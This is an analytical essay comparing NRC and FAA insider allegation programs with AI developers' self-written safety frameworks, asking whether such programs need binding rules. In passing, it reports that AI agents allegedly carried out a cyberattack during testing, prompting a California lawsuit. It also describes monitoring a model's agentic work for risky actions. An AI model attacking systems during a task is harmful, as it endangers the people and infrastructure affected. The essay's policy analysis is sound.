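# Whether insider allegation programs can work without binding safety rules

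## Insider allegation programs and AI developers' safety frameworks

An insider allegation program is a standing procedure by which a public authority receives, investigates and answers safety claims from people who work inside a company. Two US regulators run well-documented programs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial nuclear power plants and thousands of other holders of radioactive material licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation, including airlines and aircraft manufacturers. Both agencies enforce detailed safety rules, so an official investigating a worker's claim can often check it against a specific rule. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems work under far fewer such rules. They do have safety frameworks, which are documents they wrote themselves and which began as voluntary promises. It is far from clear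 that an insider program could work on the basis of these documents.

### From receipt to closure

The NRC defines an allegation as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy. A worker can make one without proving it or identifying a broken rule. NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive that governs the program, sets no threshold for accepting a concern that fits the definition. The agency accepts anonymous claims, and its staff may open a file based on a newspaper story or a social media post. It encourages workers to go to their own managers first, because the operator has the main responsibility for safety, but tells them they may come to the agency at any time (NRC, 2017). The program excludes problems that the company has already logged for correction, unless the worker can explain why the company is mishandling them.

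According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, any NRC employee who receives an allegation must promptly pass it to a coordinator, who convenes a review board. The board can order an inspection or investigation, ask the company to examine the matter, refer it to another agency, or decide that no action is needed. If the allegation points to an immediate danger, the NRC asks the company at once to investigate and correct it. The agency aims to resolve simpler allegations within six months.

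Under the directive, when the agency asks the accused company to examine itself, staff must evaluate the company's answer and record what they did to check it independently. These checks matter because relying on the company to examine itself looks like a weak point. At the end, staff record what they reviewed for each concern and whether they found it valid, and the agency sends its conclusions to the person who raised the concern. If that person writes back that the answer is wrong or incomplete, the board meets again.

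The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation, which reports directly to the head of the agency, handles safety complaints and tracks the responses, according to the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* page. FAA (2021) says that the office passes reports from airline and contractor employees to the responsible technical branch, which investigates and submits a report for approval. The report stays open until the company or agency has completed any corrective action. The NRC's rule for closing a case depends instead on a finding about validity, and people who use such programs generally want both a finding and a repair.

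### Investigating the claim and protecting the person

Protecting a person who reports a concern is a separate task, governed largely by separate laws. Within the NRC, only staff who need the person's name receive it, and review boards generally meet without using it. The agency may still release the name when public safety or a court order requires it.

Retaliation is the harder problem. NRC regulations forbid employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns, and the agency can take enforcement action against employers that do. But it cannot reinstate a worker or award lost pay. To seek either, the worker has to complain within 180 days to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor. The agencies' roles are more clearly separated in aviation. Under the statute that protects airline and aircraft-industry employees, the FAA investigates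 only the alleged safety violation, and OSHA investigates and rules on the alleged retaliation, according to FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*.

Keeping a worker's identity confidential can conflict with investigating retaliation. Investigators cannot determine whether a company punished a particular worker without naming the worker to the company, so the NRC normally declines to investigate a retaliation claim from someone who insists on confidentiality.

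Retaliation complaints and safety allegations are also judged by different standards. Before it investigates retaliation, the NRC looks for facts indicating that the worker engaged in protected activity, that the employer took adverse action, that the people responsible knew of the activity, and that the activity was at least part of their reason. The worker does not have to have been right about the reactor. A shortage of safety rules therefore mainly hinders the investigation of safety allegations. A legislature could protect AI engineers well against dismissal and still leave the authority that hears their safety claims unable to determine whether those claims are valid.

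### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is an AI developer's published document on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) explains that the original was meant to address risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but could emerge quickly. It did so through "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of capability.

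OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold called Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Once a model reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era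 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

So a framework can change what a company does, but for the first two years little besides the developers' word backed these documents. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which were also voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and pledges from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest of the nine schemes it examines. Lawmakers then adopted the companies' idea of a framework. The heavier proposals failed, including a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. More modest bills that mirrored what the industry was already doing became law in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's code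 of practice for AI models also calls for a framework.

Because of this ancestry, the laws rely on a kind of document that the developer, not the regulator, mostly writes and can revise. Anthropic, for example, put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions were minor clarifications, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite.

### The argument that such programs cannot work

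In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". Their complaint concerned protection, and they did not think reporting was pointless. They asked for an anonymous channel to company boards, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. But the same observation, turned from the protection of the person to the investigation of the claim, yields a bleaker argument:

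1. An insider program works only if it can establish claims and prompt action on them.
2. To do that, it needs something to compare a claim with.
3. Only a binding safety rule will serve.
4. AI developers' frameworks are not binding safety rules, because they are voluntary or too vague.

Therefore insider programs for AI developers cannot work.

The opening premise sets a demanding but fair standard. Programs have lesser uses. For example, the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* explains that the agency tracks the number of allegations from each plant for signs that workers are afraid to speak to their own managers. Few people would set up a program for that purpose alone.

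The NRC's rules for closing allegations show why reported facts must be compared with a standard. Staff sometimes confirm the facts a worker reported but find no safety problem or violation. The agency then acknowledges the facts and explains that it did not substantiate the alleged inadequacy. For example, a worker may be right that a valve was open overnight, but inspecting the valve cannot establish whether it should have been shut.

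The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is much less obvious than the first two. An investigator can judge a claim against a binding requirement, meaning a duty in a law, regulation, licence or order whose breach can bring a penalty. But an investigator might also compare the claim with the company's own text, ask whether the situation is dangerous regardless of any rule, or ask whether what the company told the public was true. The argument holds only if none of these alternatives works.

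The fourth premise treats voluntariness and vagueness as one problem, though they need different remedies. A legislature can make voluntary commitments binding by ordering companies to do what they wrote, but that order would not make vague commitments clearer. Anthropic's policy provides evidence of both problems. Its web page, last updated on December 2, still calls it "a voluntary framework" (Anthropic 2026). When Anthropic issued the third version, it acknowledged that its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. The same version introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic expressly said were not hard commitments. The argument is also incomplete, because even if no framework counts as a binding safety rule, the conclusion follows only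 if no other binding rule covers what AI developers do.

Not all safety frameworks are still voluntary. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers have responded by drafting separate documents for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework focused on specific regulatory obligations, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. An insider's report may therefore concern a promise that appears in only one of a developer's documents, and a duty to follow its own framework may not cover that promise. Outsiders have already begun to hold one company to its commitments. In September 2026, a watchdog group,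 the Midas Project, asserted that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the claim as a possible violation of SB 53.

### True, in breach, actionable

A program can "work" by showing that a claim is true, by showing that a breach occurred, or by giving an authority grounds to act. The argument above treats these as a single result.

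In an invented example, an OpenAI engineer reports in August 2026 that a training run on Astra is going ahead without the new isolation controls. An investigator with access to the company's records could probably confirm or refute the claim. Deciding whether the run also breached the framework would take judgment, because OpenAI might have "sufficiently minimized" the risk by other means. The law would determine whether an authority could order a correction, impose a fine or go to court, and even a clear breach of a purely voluntary document might give it no grounds to act.

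A developer can breach its own safety framework without breaking any law. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists this among a few instances in which the company fell short of "the full letter" of its requirements. The breach was small, and no statute then required the company to keep to its own interval. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but a company subject to an outside rule could not have made it by itself.

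The NRC can also substantiate a claim when no requirement has been breached. Its directive gives the example of a plant where workers do not feel free to raise safety issues. The agency treats a report of this as an allegation, investigates it, and can substantiate it, but cannot issue a Notice of Violation, its formal citation for breaking a requirement, because no regulation applies. It substantiated allegations of this kind about the operations department at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. Such a finding has some effect because it feeds into the NRC's assessment of the plant's performance. It is unclear how much of that effect depends on the NRC's other powers over the plant, which an authority for AI might not have. Still, the example counts against the premise that allegation programs need binding safety rules, at least for substantiating claims.

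An authority may also find grounds to act outside safety regulation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out during testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's general provisions on unfair competition and public nuisance, which were not written with AI in mind. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and it will have to prove that in court.

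## What nuclear and aviation regulators judge an allegation against

Nuclear and aviation regulators both have many binding safety rules, but they use them at different stages of handling an insider's allegation. The FAA asks near the start whether someone probably broke a rule. The NRC can accept, investigate and substantiate an allegation without asking that, although it needs a rule before it sends in its special investigators or cites a company for a violation. The NRC's program therefore suggests that a regulator can judge an allegation against something other than a binding safety rule.

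### Two admission tests

The NRC's definition of an allegation covers "impropriety or inadequacy associated with NRC-regulated activities". Impropriety means someone doing what they should not. Inadequacy is broader, because a test schedule or a safety analysis can be inadequate even when everyone has followed it. NRC staff interpret "NRC-regulated activities" broadly, counting any concern within the scope of the agency's mission. The public definition, in NRC's *What is an Allegation*, adds that concerns are "not limited to matters that constitute a potential violation of NRC requirements".

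Most of the directive's exclusions are about who should handle a matter, and none rules out a claim because no regulation covers it. Ordinary workplace safety goes to OSHA, misconduct by NRC staff goes to the agency's inspector general, and a petition for a new rule follows its own formal process. An engineer who mentions a defect to an NRC inspector as part of the job is making an allegation only if the engineer is also dissatisfied with how the company is handling it.

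The FAA's test is narrower. According to the FAA's *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, the agency investigates possible violations of federal regulations, orders or standards on aviation safety. Its Office of Audit and Evaluation reviews every safety allegation and "assesses the likelihood that a violation occurred".

AIR21, the statute that protects airline and aircraft-industry workers from retaliation, uses similar terms. As the FAA summarises it, an employer may not punish a worker for providing information about "any violation of any order, regulation, or standard" of the agency, or of other federal law on air carrier safety. The FAA's examples of a standard include approved training programs, exemptions, waivers, and accepted or approved manuals, so a document that an airline wrote for itself can count.

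The two tests give different results when the rule itself is the problem. Suppose a reactor technician believes that a valve starts to stick after a year. The licence allows two years between tests, and the plant has kept to that interval. The NRC can treat the technician's concern as an assertion of inadequacy. Now suppose a mechanic has followed an FAA-approved repair instruction exactly and thinks the instruction is unsafe. The FAA may well want to know, but its audit office assesses the likelihood of a violation, and the mechanic has no violation by the airline to report.

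The NRC applies a stricter test once a claim is inside the program. Its most intrusive form of inquiry, the wrongdoing investigation, depends on a rule. The agency defines wrongdoing as a violation of requirements that is deliberate or results from careless disregard. A separate Office of Investigations handles such cases. Before it begins, technical staff should supply a draft Notice of Violation showing which regulation someone may have willfully broken. The investigators may close a case early if the alleged facts, even if true, would violate no requirement. They need guidance from the agency's commissioners before fully investigating a person's character or integrity on grounds unrelated to a violation. A claim of inadequacy can still lead to an inspection or a technical review, and investigators can help with interviews when no one has pointed to specific wrongdoing.

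### A skipped valve test

In a hypothetical case, an operator at a nuclear plant tells the NRC that colleagues signed for a quarterly cooling-water valve test that nobody had performed. The claim clearly asserts impropriety. The coordinator opens an allegation file and needs to know whether the missed test is already in the plant's corrective action program, the company's log of problems awaiting repair, because an entry there would normally exclude the claim.

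A review board normally meets within 30 days to weigh the allegation's safety significance and decide how to look into it. The directive favours asking the company for information, but staff generally should not do so in certain circumstances, such as when the request could expose the worker or compromise an investigation, or when the accusations are against the senior managers who would receive the request. A letter asking whether employees falsified test records could warn the people involved, so the board would have good reason to send an inspector instead. The inspector need not reveal the purpose of the visit, and the inspection report should discuss the valve without acknowledging that anyone made an allegation.

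Suppose an operator at a nuclear plant alleges that a valve test was signed off but never done. The inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first checks the technical specifications, the part of the operating licence that sets testing requirements for safety equipment. In this example, they require a test of the valve every three months. The inspector then reads the plant's test procedure to learn what the test involves, and compares the signed test record with the control-room log and equipment data for that day. If the valve never moved, the operator's claim is true. The plant has also breached its licence, which gives the NRC grounds to act.

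The false signature also raises the question of whether the violation was willful. Inspectors look for signs that it was, but under NRC screening guidance only the agency's lawyers can make that determination, using facts gathered by investigators. The draft Notice of Violation would cite the technical specifications for the missed test and, for the signature, the regulation requiring plants to keep complete and accurate records. The investigators spend up to 90 days on a preliminary evaluation before they set a completion date. If they substantiate the wrongdoing, they inform the Department of Justice, which may prosecute. The NRC can tell the operator its conclusion once it has notified the company, without waiting for the final penalty.

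### A repair outside approved data

Suppose an airline mechanic reports that a crew patched fuselage damage by a method outside the approved data, the engineering instructions that the FAA has approved for such repairs. The mechanic has to give a name on the FAA's electronic complaint form, because the AIR21 program does not take anonymous complaints. Anonymous reports go through the FAA's hotline. The FAA keeps the mechanic's identity from the airline, and its inspectors do not reveal that they are investigating a whistleblower's complaint.

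The audit office can easily see a possible violation here, because federal regulations require major repairs on an airliner to follow approved data. The inspector compares the aircraft's maintenance record, which should describe what the crew did, with the manufacturer's structural repair manual. If the manual does not include the method, the inspector asks for any separate engineering approval covering this particular damage. An airline with that approval has not broken the rule, even though the mechanic described the patch accurately and was right that it is not in the manual.

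Major repairs also require approved data, while minor repairs need only a method acceptable to the FAA. The inspector may therefore have to check the regulatory definition of a major repair, which could decide the case before anyone examines the patch's strength. The patch could violate the rule even if it is sound, and if the approved data were wrong, it could comply and still be weak. Investigators who judge a claim against a rule are relying on the people who wrote it to have set the right requirements.

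If the airline then dismisses the mechanic, the mechanic has 90 days from learning of the dismissal to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. OSHA has to tell the airline who complained and what the complaint alleges, so the confidentiality the FAA offered does not extend to the OSHA complaint.

In both invented cases, a regulator had approved the decisive text before the dispute began. This makes the inspectors' work much easier, because they do not have to work out from first principles how often a valve needs testing or how to repair a fuselage.

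### What the NRC's figures show

The agencies' records show how often reports succeed when such texts exist. The NRC posts monthly tables of allegations by site. According to NRC's *Statistics on Allegations*, the outcome tables are subsets of the table of allegations received. The January 2026 set covers allegations made since January 2022. The totals below are sums of the site entries in NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (CY stands for calendar year), *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* and *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*.

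| January 2022 to January 2026 | Received | Still open | Substantiated | With regulatory response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 678 | 102 | 117 | 3 |
| Non-operating reactors | 52 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Fuel facilities | 50 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 780 | 114 | 134 | 3 |

The NRC had thus substantiated about 17% of the allegations, or about 20% excluding those still open. Both percentages count an allegation as substantiated if the agency confirmed at least one concern in it. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns, so the NRC may have confirmed a minor concern and rejected a serious one in the same allegation. The NRC's trends report for 2024 counts individual concerns instead, and gives five-year averages of about 22% substantiated for reactors and 47% for materials licensees, a group that includes fuel plants, hospitals and sellers of radioactive products.

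The tables also do not separate insiders' reports from others. They cover all sources outside the agency, including members of the public and the companies themselves. In 2024, 48% of the wrongdoing concerns that entered the program came from companies officially reporting suspected misconduct.

The last column counts regulatory responses. A response can be a violation, an inspection finding, an order, a formal demand for information, or a letter warning a company that its workers may be afraid to speak up. Three responses to 134 substantiated allegations would mean that the NRC took formal action on about 2% of the claims it confirmed.

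That figure is probably too low. The November 2024 edition of the same NRC table, which covers allegations made since January 2020, lists 32 with a regulatory response. A companion table lists about 165 substantiated allegations for the same period, so roughly one in five led to formal action. The different periods do not explain the drop in the January 2026 edition. That edition covers 2022 and 2023 but lists no allegations about the River Bend plant in Louisiana or the South Texas plant, while the older edition lists five about River Bend from 2023 and four about South Texas from 2022.

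Both editions define a regulatory response the same way. The count had already fallen to four in the NRC's November 2025 edition. In that edition, a line about fuel facilities refers to "Significant Enforcement", while the older wording was "Enforcement". Staff may have begun to count only the more serious actions, or the newer tables may be incomplete.

More recent figures do not resolve the matter. The NRC received 852 allegations between the start of 2022 and June 2026. For June, it posted two tables under the heading of regulatory response. One lists 148 allegations, but its entries almost match those in the May table of substantiated allegations, so it is almost certainly mislabeled. The other lists the same three allegations as in January. Taken at face value, the first table would suggest that the agency acts on every allegation it substantiates, and the second that it acts on hardly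 any.

Even a reliable count would show only that the NRC often confirms something in an allegation without taking formal action. The company may still have fixed the problem, since it can do so without receiving a citation. Some confirmed concerns, such as those about the work environment at Saint Lucie, breach no regulation. The NRC substantiated seven of the 21 allegations it received about that plant in 2024, and the January 2026 table lists no regulatory response for it.

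The number of responses may exceed the number of violations. The NRC notes that one action may be associated with several allegations about the same matter, so a single citation at River Bend could account for all five entries from 2023.

### Why most reports do not succeed

The Seattle Times found that more than 90% of safety complaints to the FAA from 2020 to 2023 ended with no violation found. The NRC's 17% substantiation rate is not evidence that the nuclear program works about twice as well, because it can include inadequacies that break no rule, while the newspaper's figure counts only violations. The NRC's table of regulatory responses is a closer but still imperfect match. Even by the larger November 2024 count, formal action followed well under a tenth of the allegations received.

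Rates may be low because many claims are weak. The NRC accepts any concern that fits its definition, so it should expect many to be mistaken. It also excludes faults that companies have already logged, which keeps some of the claims most likely to be true out of the statistics. The remaining reports are more likely to be those on which the worker and the company disagree.

Retaliation complaints lower the success rate in a different way. They were the largest category of concerns in 2024, and only 41% of those from reactor sites passed the initial test of containing enough facts to suggest retaliation. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 retaliation concerns, though most of those that merited investigation were still open. Of the complaints that had passed the initial test and then closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after the agency had offered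 mediation or an investigation. Withdrawals lower the success rate whether or not the complaints were sound.

Weak investigation is another possibility, and critics have long raised it. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to the accused company for action and response, and asked the NRC to refer as few as it could. The current directive is more guarded but still tells staff to request information from the company whenever possible and appropriate.

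When the NRC makes these requests, it expects the company to use qualified, independent reviewers and to justify the number of people it interviewed and the size of the sample of records or equipment it checked. If the company's answer is not thorough, NRC staff may ask for more or investigate themselves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff enforce these conditions, because the published tables do not separate allegations that companies examined from those that NRC inspectors examined.

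A narrow test can also produce low rates, and this affects the FAA's figure more than the NRC's. The FAA's figure does not separate three kinds of "no violation found" cases: false claims, true claims that inspectors could not prove, and true reports of hazards that no regulation covers. The NRC partly avoids this problem because it can confirm an inadequacy without citing a rule. But its unsubstantiated claims still include false ones, ones that staff closed for lack of information, and ones that were right about the facts but wrong about the safety implications.

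The NRC applies the same directive to reactors and materials licensees, yet it confirms concerns about materials licensees at about twice the rate. This suggests that the wording of the admission test does not determine the outcome. One likely reason for the difference is that many concerns about materials licensees are easy to check. In recent years the agency has received many reports about products such as gunsights and smoke detectors sold online. Distributors of these products need a specific licence, and staff can look up whether a seller has one. A dispute about whether reactor managers discourage criticism takes far longer to resolve and leaves more room for doubt.

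This is some evidence that precise binding rules help investigators, since a licence requirement is about as precise as a rule can be. It is weaker evidence that investigators need such rules, since the NRC confirmed the work-environment concerns at Saint Lucie without one.

The argument against insider programs starts from the premise that a program works only if it can establish claims and prompt action on them. If "works" meant that most reports succeed, these figures would rule out both agencies' programs, even though both agencies have extensive binding rules. The premise is more plausible if it means that a well-founded report should have a good chance of being confirmed and acted on. Success rates cannot test that, because nobody knows how many of the rejected claims were true. A program that confirmed every valid claim could have the same 17% rate as one that missed half of them.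 To find out, independent experts would have to re-examine a sample of closed cases.

A low confirmation rate in a future insider program covering AI developers would not by itself show that the lack of a binding safety rule caused it. Mistaken reports or poor access to a developer's records could also explain it.

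## Self-written procedures and non-binding commitments in nuclear and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators judge insiders' claims against documents that the companies wrote, as well as against binding safety rules. The companies supply much of the detail because no regulation could set an inspection interval for every pump in a reactor or a torque for every bolt in a fuselage. General regulations make some of these documents enforceable, but regulators also use others that are only promises. This is evidence against the argument that insider programs need binding safety rules because an investigator can't judge a claim without one.

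### The duty to follow one's own procedures

Appendix B of the NRC's reactor licensing rules, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (eCFR), covers quality assurance. Criterion V requires a plant to have written instructions, procedures or drawings for work that affects the quality of safety-related equipment, and to do the work as written. These documents must suit the circumstances and include criteria for telling whether important work has succeeded. Criterion II requires the company to carry out its quality assurance program as a whole according to its own written policies and procedures throughout the plant's life.

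Suppose a plant's maintenance procedure tells technicians to inspect a rubber joint in a safety-related cooling-water pipe every 18 months. The plant's engineers chose the interval, and no regulation mentions the joint. A technician tells the NRC that the last inspection was 26 months ago. An inspector can check this by comparing the procedure with the plant's work records, without having to work out how fast rubber ages. If the technician is right, the plant has violated Criterion V.

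The consequences would probably be mild. Under its Enforcement Policy, NRC (2025) generally takes no formal action over a low-significance violation at a reactor if the company logs it for correction and restores compliance within a reasonable time. This leniency doesn't normally cover repeated or willful violations. Companies must correct even minor violations that inspectors wouldn't normally write up. The technician's claim could therefore be confirmed and the joint inspected without the company paying a fine.

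A company that writes its own procedures can also rewrite them. If the plant had changed the interval to 30 months last year, the same 26-month gap would have complied with the procedure. Anthropic similarly lengthened its evaluation interval after missing it. A nuclear plant has somewhat less freedom. It would have to be able to justify 30 months as suited to the circumstances, and the NRC could still cite it for a breach before the change. It also needs the NRC's approval before it weakens the commitments in its quality assurance program description. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) makes this restriction a condition of every reactor operating licence.

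The FAA imposes a comparable duty on production approval holders, the companies it has authorised to manufacture aircraft or parts. Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations lists what a manufacturer's quality system must cover, including the calibration of measuring equipment. The manufacturer writes the procedures, describes the system in a manual that it submits for FAA approval, and must then follow the approved system. If its procedures require a gauge to be recalibrated every 18 months, a worker who reports an overdue gauge is reporting a possible violation of Part 21, even though Part 21 does not set that interval. The FAA can review any change to the system, and the manufacturer must notify it immediately of changes that may affect the inspection or airworthiness of its products.

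Workers at Boeing's 737 factory departed from such a system before a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight in January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had opened the plug during production without creating the record that Boeing's own process required, and that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to secure it. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations that included failing to follow its quality system.

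Criterion V and Part 21 are themselves binding rules, but if they count as sufficient, the premise becomes much easier to satisfy. They impose a short, general duty to follow a document, and the company supplies most of the safety content. A legislature could impose the same kind of duty on AI developers without first deciding which safeguards a model needs, as California has done.

### Promises that are not requirements

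Nuclear companies also make regulatory commitments, which are written promises to the NRC that are not themselves binding. For example, after a rubber joint bursts at another plant, a company might write to the NRC promising to inspect its own joints every 18 months. That promise becomes binding only if the NRC puts it into a licence condition or an order.

A company can usually change a non-binding commitment without the NRC's permission. Under NEI 99-04, the nuclear industry guidance that NRC staff endorsed in 2000, the company evaluates the change itself. It considers, among other things, whether the change is significant for safety and whether it needs the original commitment to comply with a binding requirement. Depending on the answers, the company may have to consult the NRC first, report the change, or only keep a record of it.

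If a company instead misses an inspection without changing the commitment, the NRC can send a Notice of Deviation, which its Enforcement Policy provides for failures to satisfy commitments that are not legally binding. The notice carries no fine, but in it the NRC asks the company to describe in writing what it has done or will do to correct the problem, the results so far, and when it will finish. A contractor that misses a non-binding commitment can receive a similar Notice of Nonconformance.

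If the plant made its commitment in a letter instead of a procedure, the inspector can compare the letter with the same work records and establish just as firmly that the plant missed the inspection. A precise promise and a reliable record are enough to substantiate the technician's claim, which counts directly against the premise that only a binding safety rule will serve. However, they do not give the NRC the same power to act on the claim.

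The two documents often overlap. Maintenance crews work from procedures, so a company that promises the NRC an inspection every 18 months will normally write that interval into a procedure. If the joint is safety-related, missing the inspection would then violate Criterion V as well as break the promise.

The NRC also uses non-binding standards when it assesses how well a company runs a reactor. Inspectors look for performance deficiencies. A law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), describes these as failures to meet a requirement or standard when the company could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The standard can be the company's own, since NRC enforcement guidance includes failures to meet "self-imposed standards" among possible inspection findings, whether or not they violate a regulation.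 For example, the letter accompanying a June 2024 inspection report, NRC's *Point Beach Nuclear Plant*, lists one finding of very low safety significance at that Wisconsin plant, with no associated violation.

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. The NRC grades findings from green, the least significant, through white and yellow to red, and may adjust its oversight of the plant in response. In May 2026 it added screening questions and numerical thresholds to separate minor deficiencies from findings earlier in the process. According to Morgan Lewis, one of the new criteria treats a deficiency as minor if the affected accident-mitigation system remained functional without repairs or other compensating measures. If the system remained functional after such measures, the deficiency is a green finding.

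If the rubber joint belonged to such a system, a late inspection that showed it was sound would therefore probably produce no finding. The technician would have been right that the plant broke its promise, but the NRC would not count this against the plant in its assessment. A finding can also be significant when the company broke neither a requirement nor a commitment. In its guidance, the NRC tells staff to follow up such cases under the backfit rule, which limits when the agency can impose new requirements on a plant it has already licensed.

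### From a promise to an order

The NRC can also make a promise harder to abandon. Suppose inspectors learn that the company has missed several inspections and that one joint has begun to crack. The company agrees to check every joint within a month and to keep to the 18-month interval afterwards. The NRC can record that agreement in a confirmatory action letter. The August 2025 policy defines such a letter as confirming a voluntary agreement to remove significant concerns about safety, security or the environment.

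The letter does not make a missed inspection a violation. But the NRC expects companies to keep the commitments they make in this way, and under its policy it will consider issuing orders to ensure that they do.

A confirmatory order also starts with an agreement on terms, but the result is a binding requirement. If the plant missed the next inspection after such an order, the technician would be reporting a violation, and the NRC could impose a fine. The base penalty for power reactors was $360,000 in August 2025.

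The NRC can issue other orders without a company's consent. These can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and they can take effect immediately, without a prior hearing, if public health or safety requires it or if the conduct was willful. Companies therefore have a reason to negotiate, since agreeing to terms lets them influence the schedule and wording. The agency uses its stronger powers fairly often. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated actions in 2025, a category that includes fines, orders and notices of more serious violations.

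| Where the 18-month promise appears | Status of a missed inspection | Possible NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| Plant procedure for safety-related equipment | Violation of Criterion V | Correction without formal enforcement, or a Notice of Violation |
| Regulatory commitment in a letter | Unmet commitment | Notice of Deviation |
| Confirmatory action letter | Unmet voluntary agreement | Notice of Deviation or an order |
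| Confirmatory order | Violation of the order | Notice of Violation, fine or further order |

The NRC revised its Enforcement Policy in February 2026. The summary in NRC (2026) lists no change to Notices of Deviation. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) mentions an updated definition of the confirmatory action letter.

### When staff are afraid to speak

Checking whether employees feel free to criticise their managers is much harder than checking an 18-month interval. In a 1996 policy statement, the NRC said it expected companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. A company cannot violate a policy statement as it can a regulation. The NRC does ban retaliation, but a whole department can become fearful without anyone being able to prove that a manager punished a particular worker.

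The NRC uses the term "chilled work environment" when workers' fear of raising safety concerns extends beyond isolated cases. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) attributes severe safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio to managers ignoring workers or retaliating against them. The NRC's 2023 inspection procedure for corrective action programs therefore makes it an objective for inspectors to confirm that a plant has established a safety-conscious work environment.

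Allegations led the inspectors to the problem at Saint Lucie. Workers and anonymous sources made 20 allegations about the plant in 2024, compared with four the year before. The median for operating reactor sites was three. According to the NRC trends report, ten of the concerns about Saint Lucie alleged a chilling effect, and most of the concerns the agency received involved the operations department, which runs the reactors.

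In a routine inspection completed that June, inspectors interviewed 12 people from four other departments. The inspectors concluded that these employees felt free to raise safety concerns, although most were hesitant to use the company's internal concerns program. A separate evaluation, led by an NRC-qualified safety culture assessor, covered about 75 people in operations. It found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled environment and that most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command.

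The inspection report gave reasons for the fear, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida nuclear plant workers were too afraid to report safety concerns* (2025). Employees widely knew of incidents in which senior managers had reacted to safety concerns in ways that workers could perceive as retaliation. Some employees feared the company would record their computers' addresses if they submitted anonymous complaints online, so they passed their concerns through a union representative instead. Operators thought that top managers had "the singular focus of furthering production goals".

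The NRC could judge this without a precise rule because it could ask employees whether they would report a safety problem to their managers. Asking many people also reduces the risk of mistaking one person's grievance for a general pattern. Where assessors use focus groups, NRC guidance provides for two assessors to lead separate groups from the same part of the plant, with participants the agency selects at random. Answers still depend on whether employees trust the interviewers, and frightened people may understate the problem. But that bias would make a chilled environment harder to find, so it does not undermine the result at Saint Lucie.

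Under its regulation against retaliation, the NRC received six concerns about the same plant, Saint Lucie, in 2024 and closed all of them without substantiating any. A third of the people who had raised them decided not to pursue them. The non-binding expectation was a more useful basis for judgment in this case because it allowed investigators to look at the condition of a whole department, while the binding rule required proof of why a manager had acted against a particular person.

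But it gave the NRC less power to punish. The agency cited no violation for the chilled environment. It often sends a public "chilling effect letter" when it concludes that such an environment needs correction, but it sent none to any company in 2024. A spokesperson for Florida Power & Light, which operates the plant, told the Tampa Bay Times that inspectors had not cited the company because it was already working to correct the issues. That may explain why the NRC sent no letter, but it does not fully explain the missing citation, because the agency had no regulation to cite.

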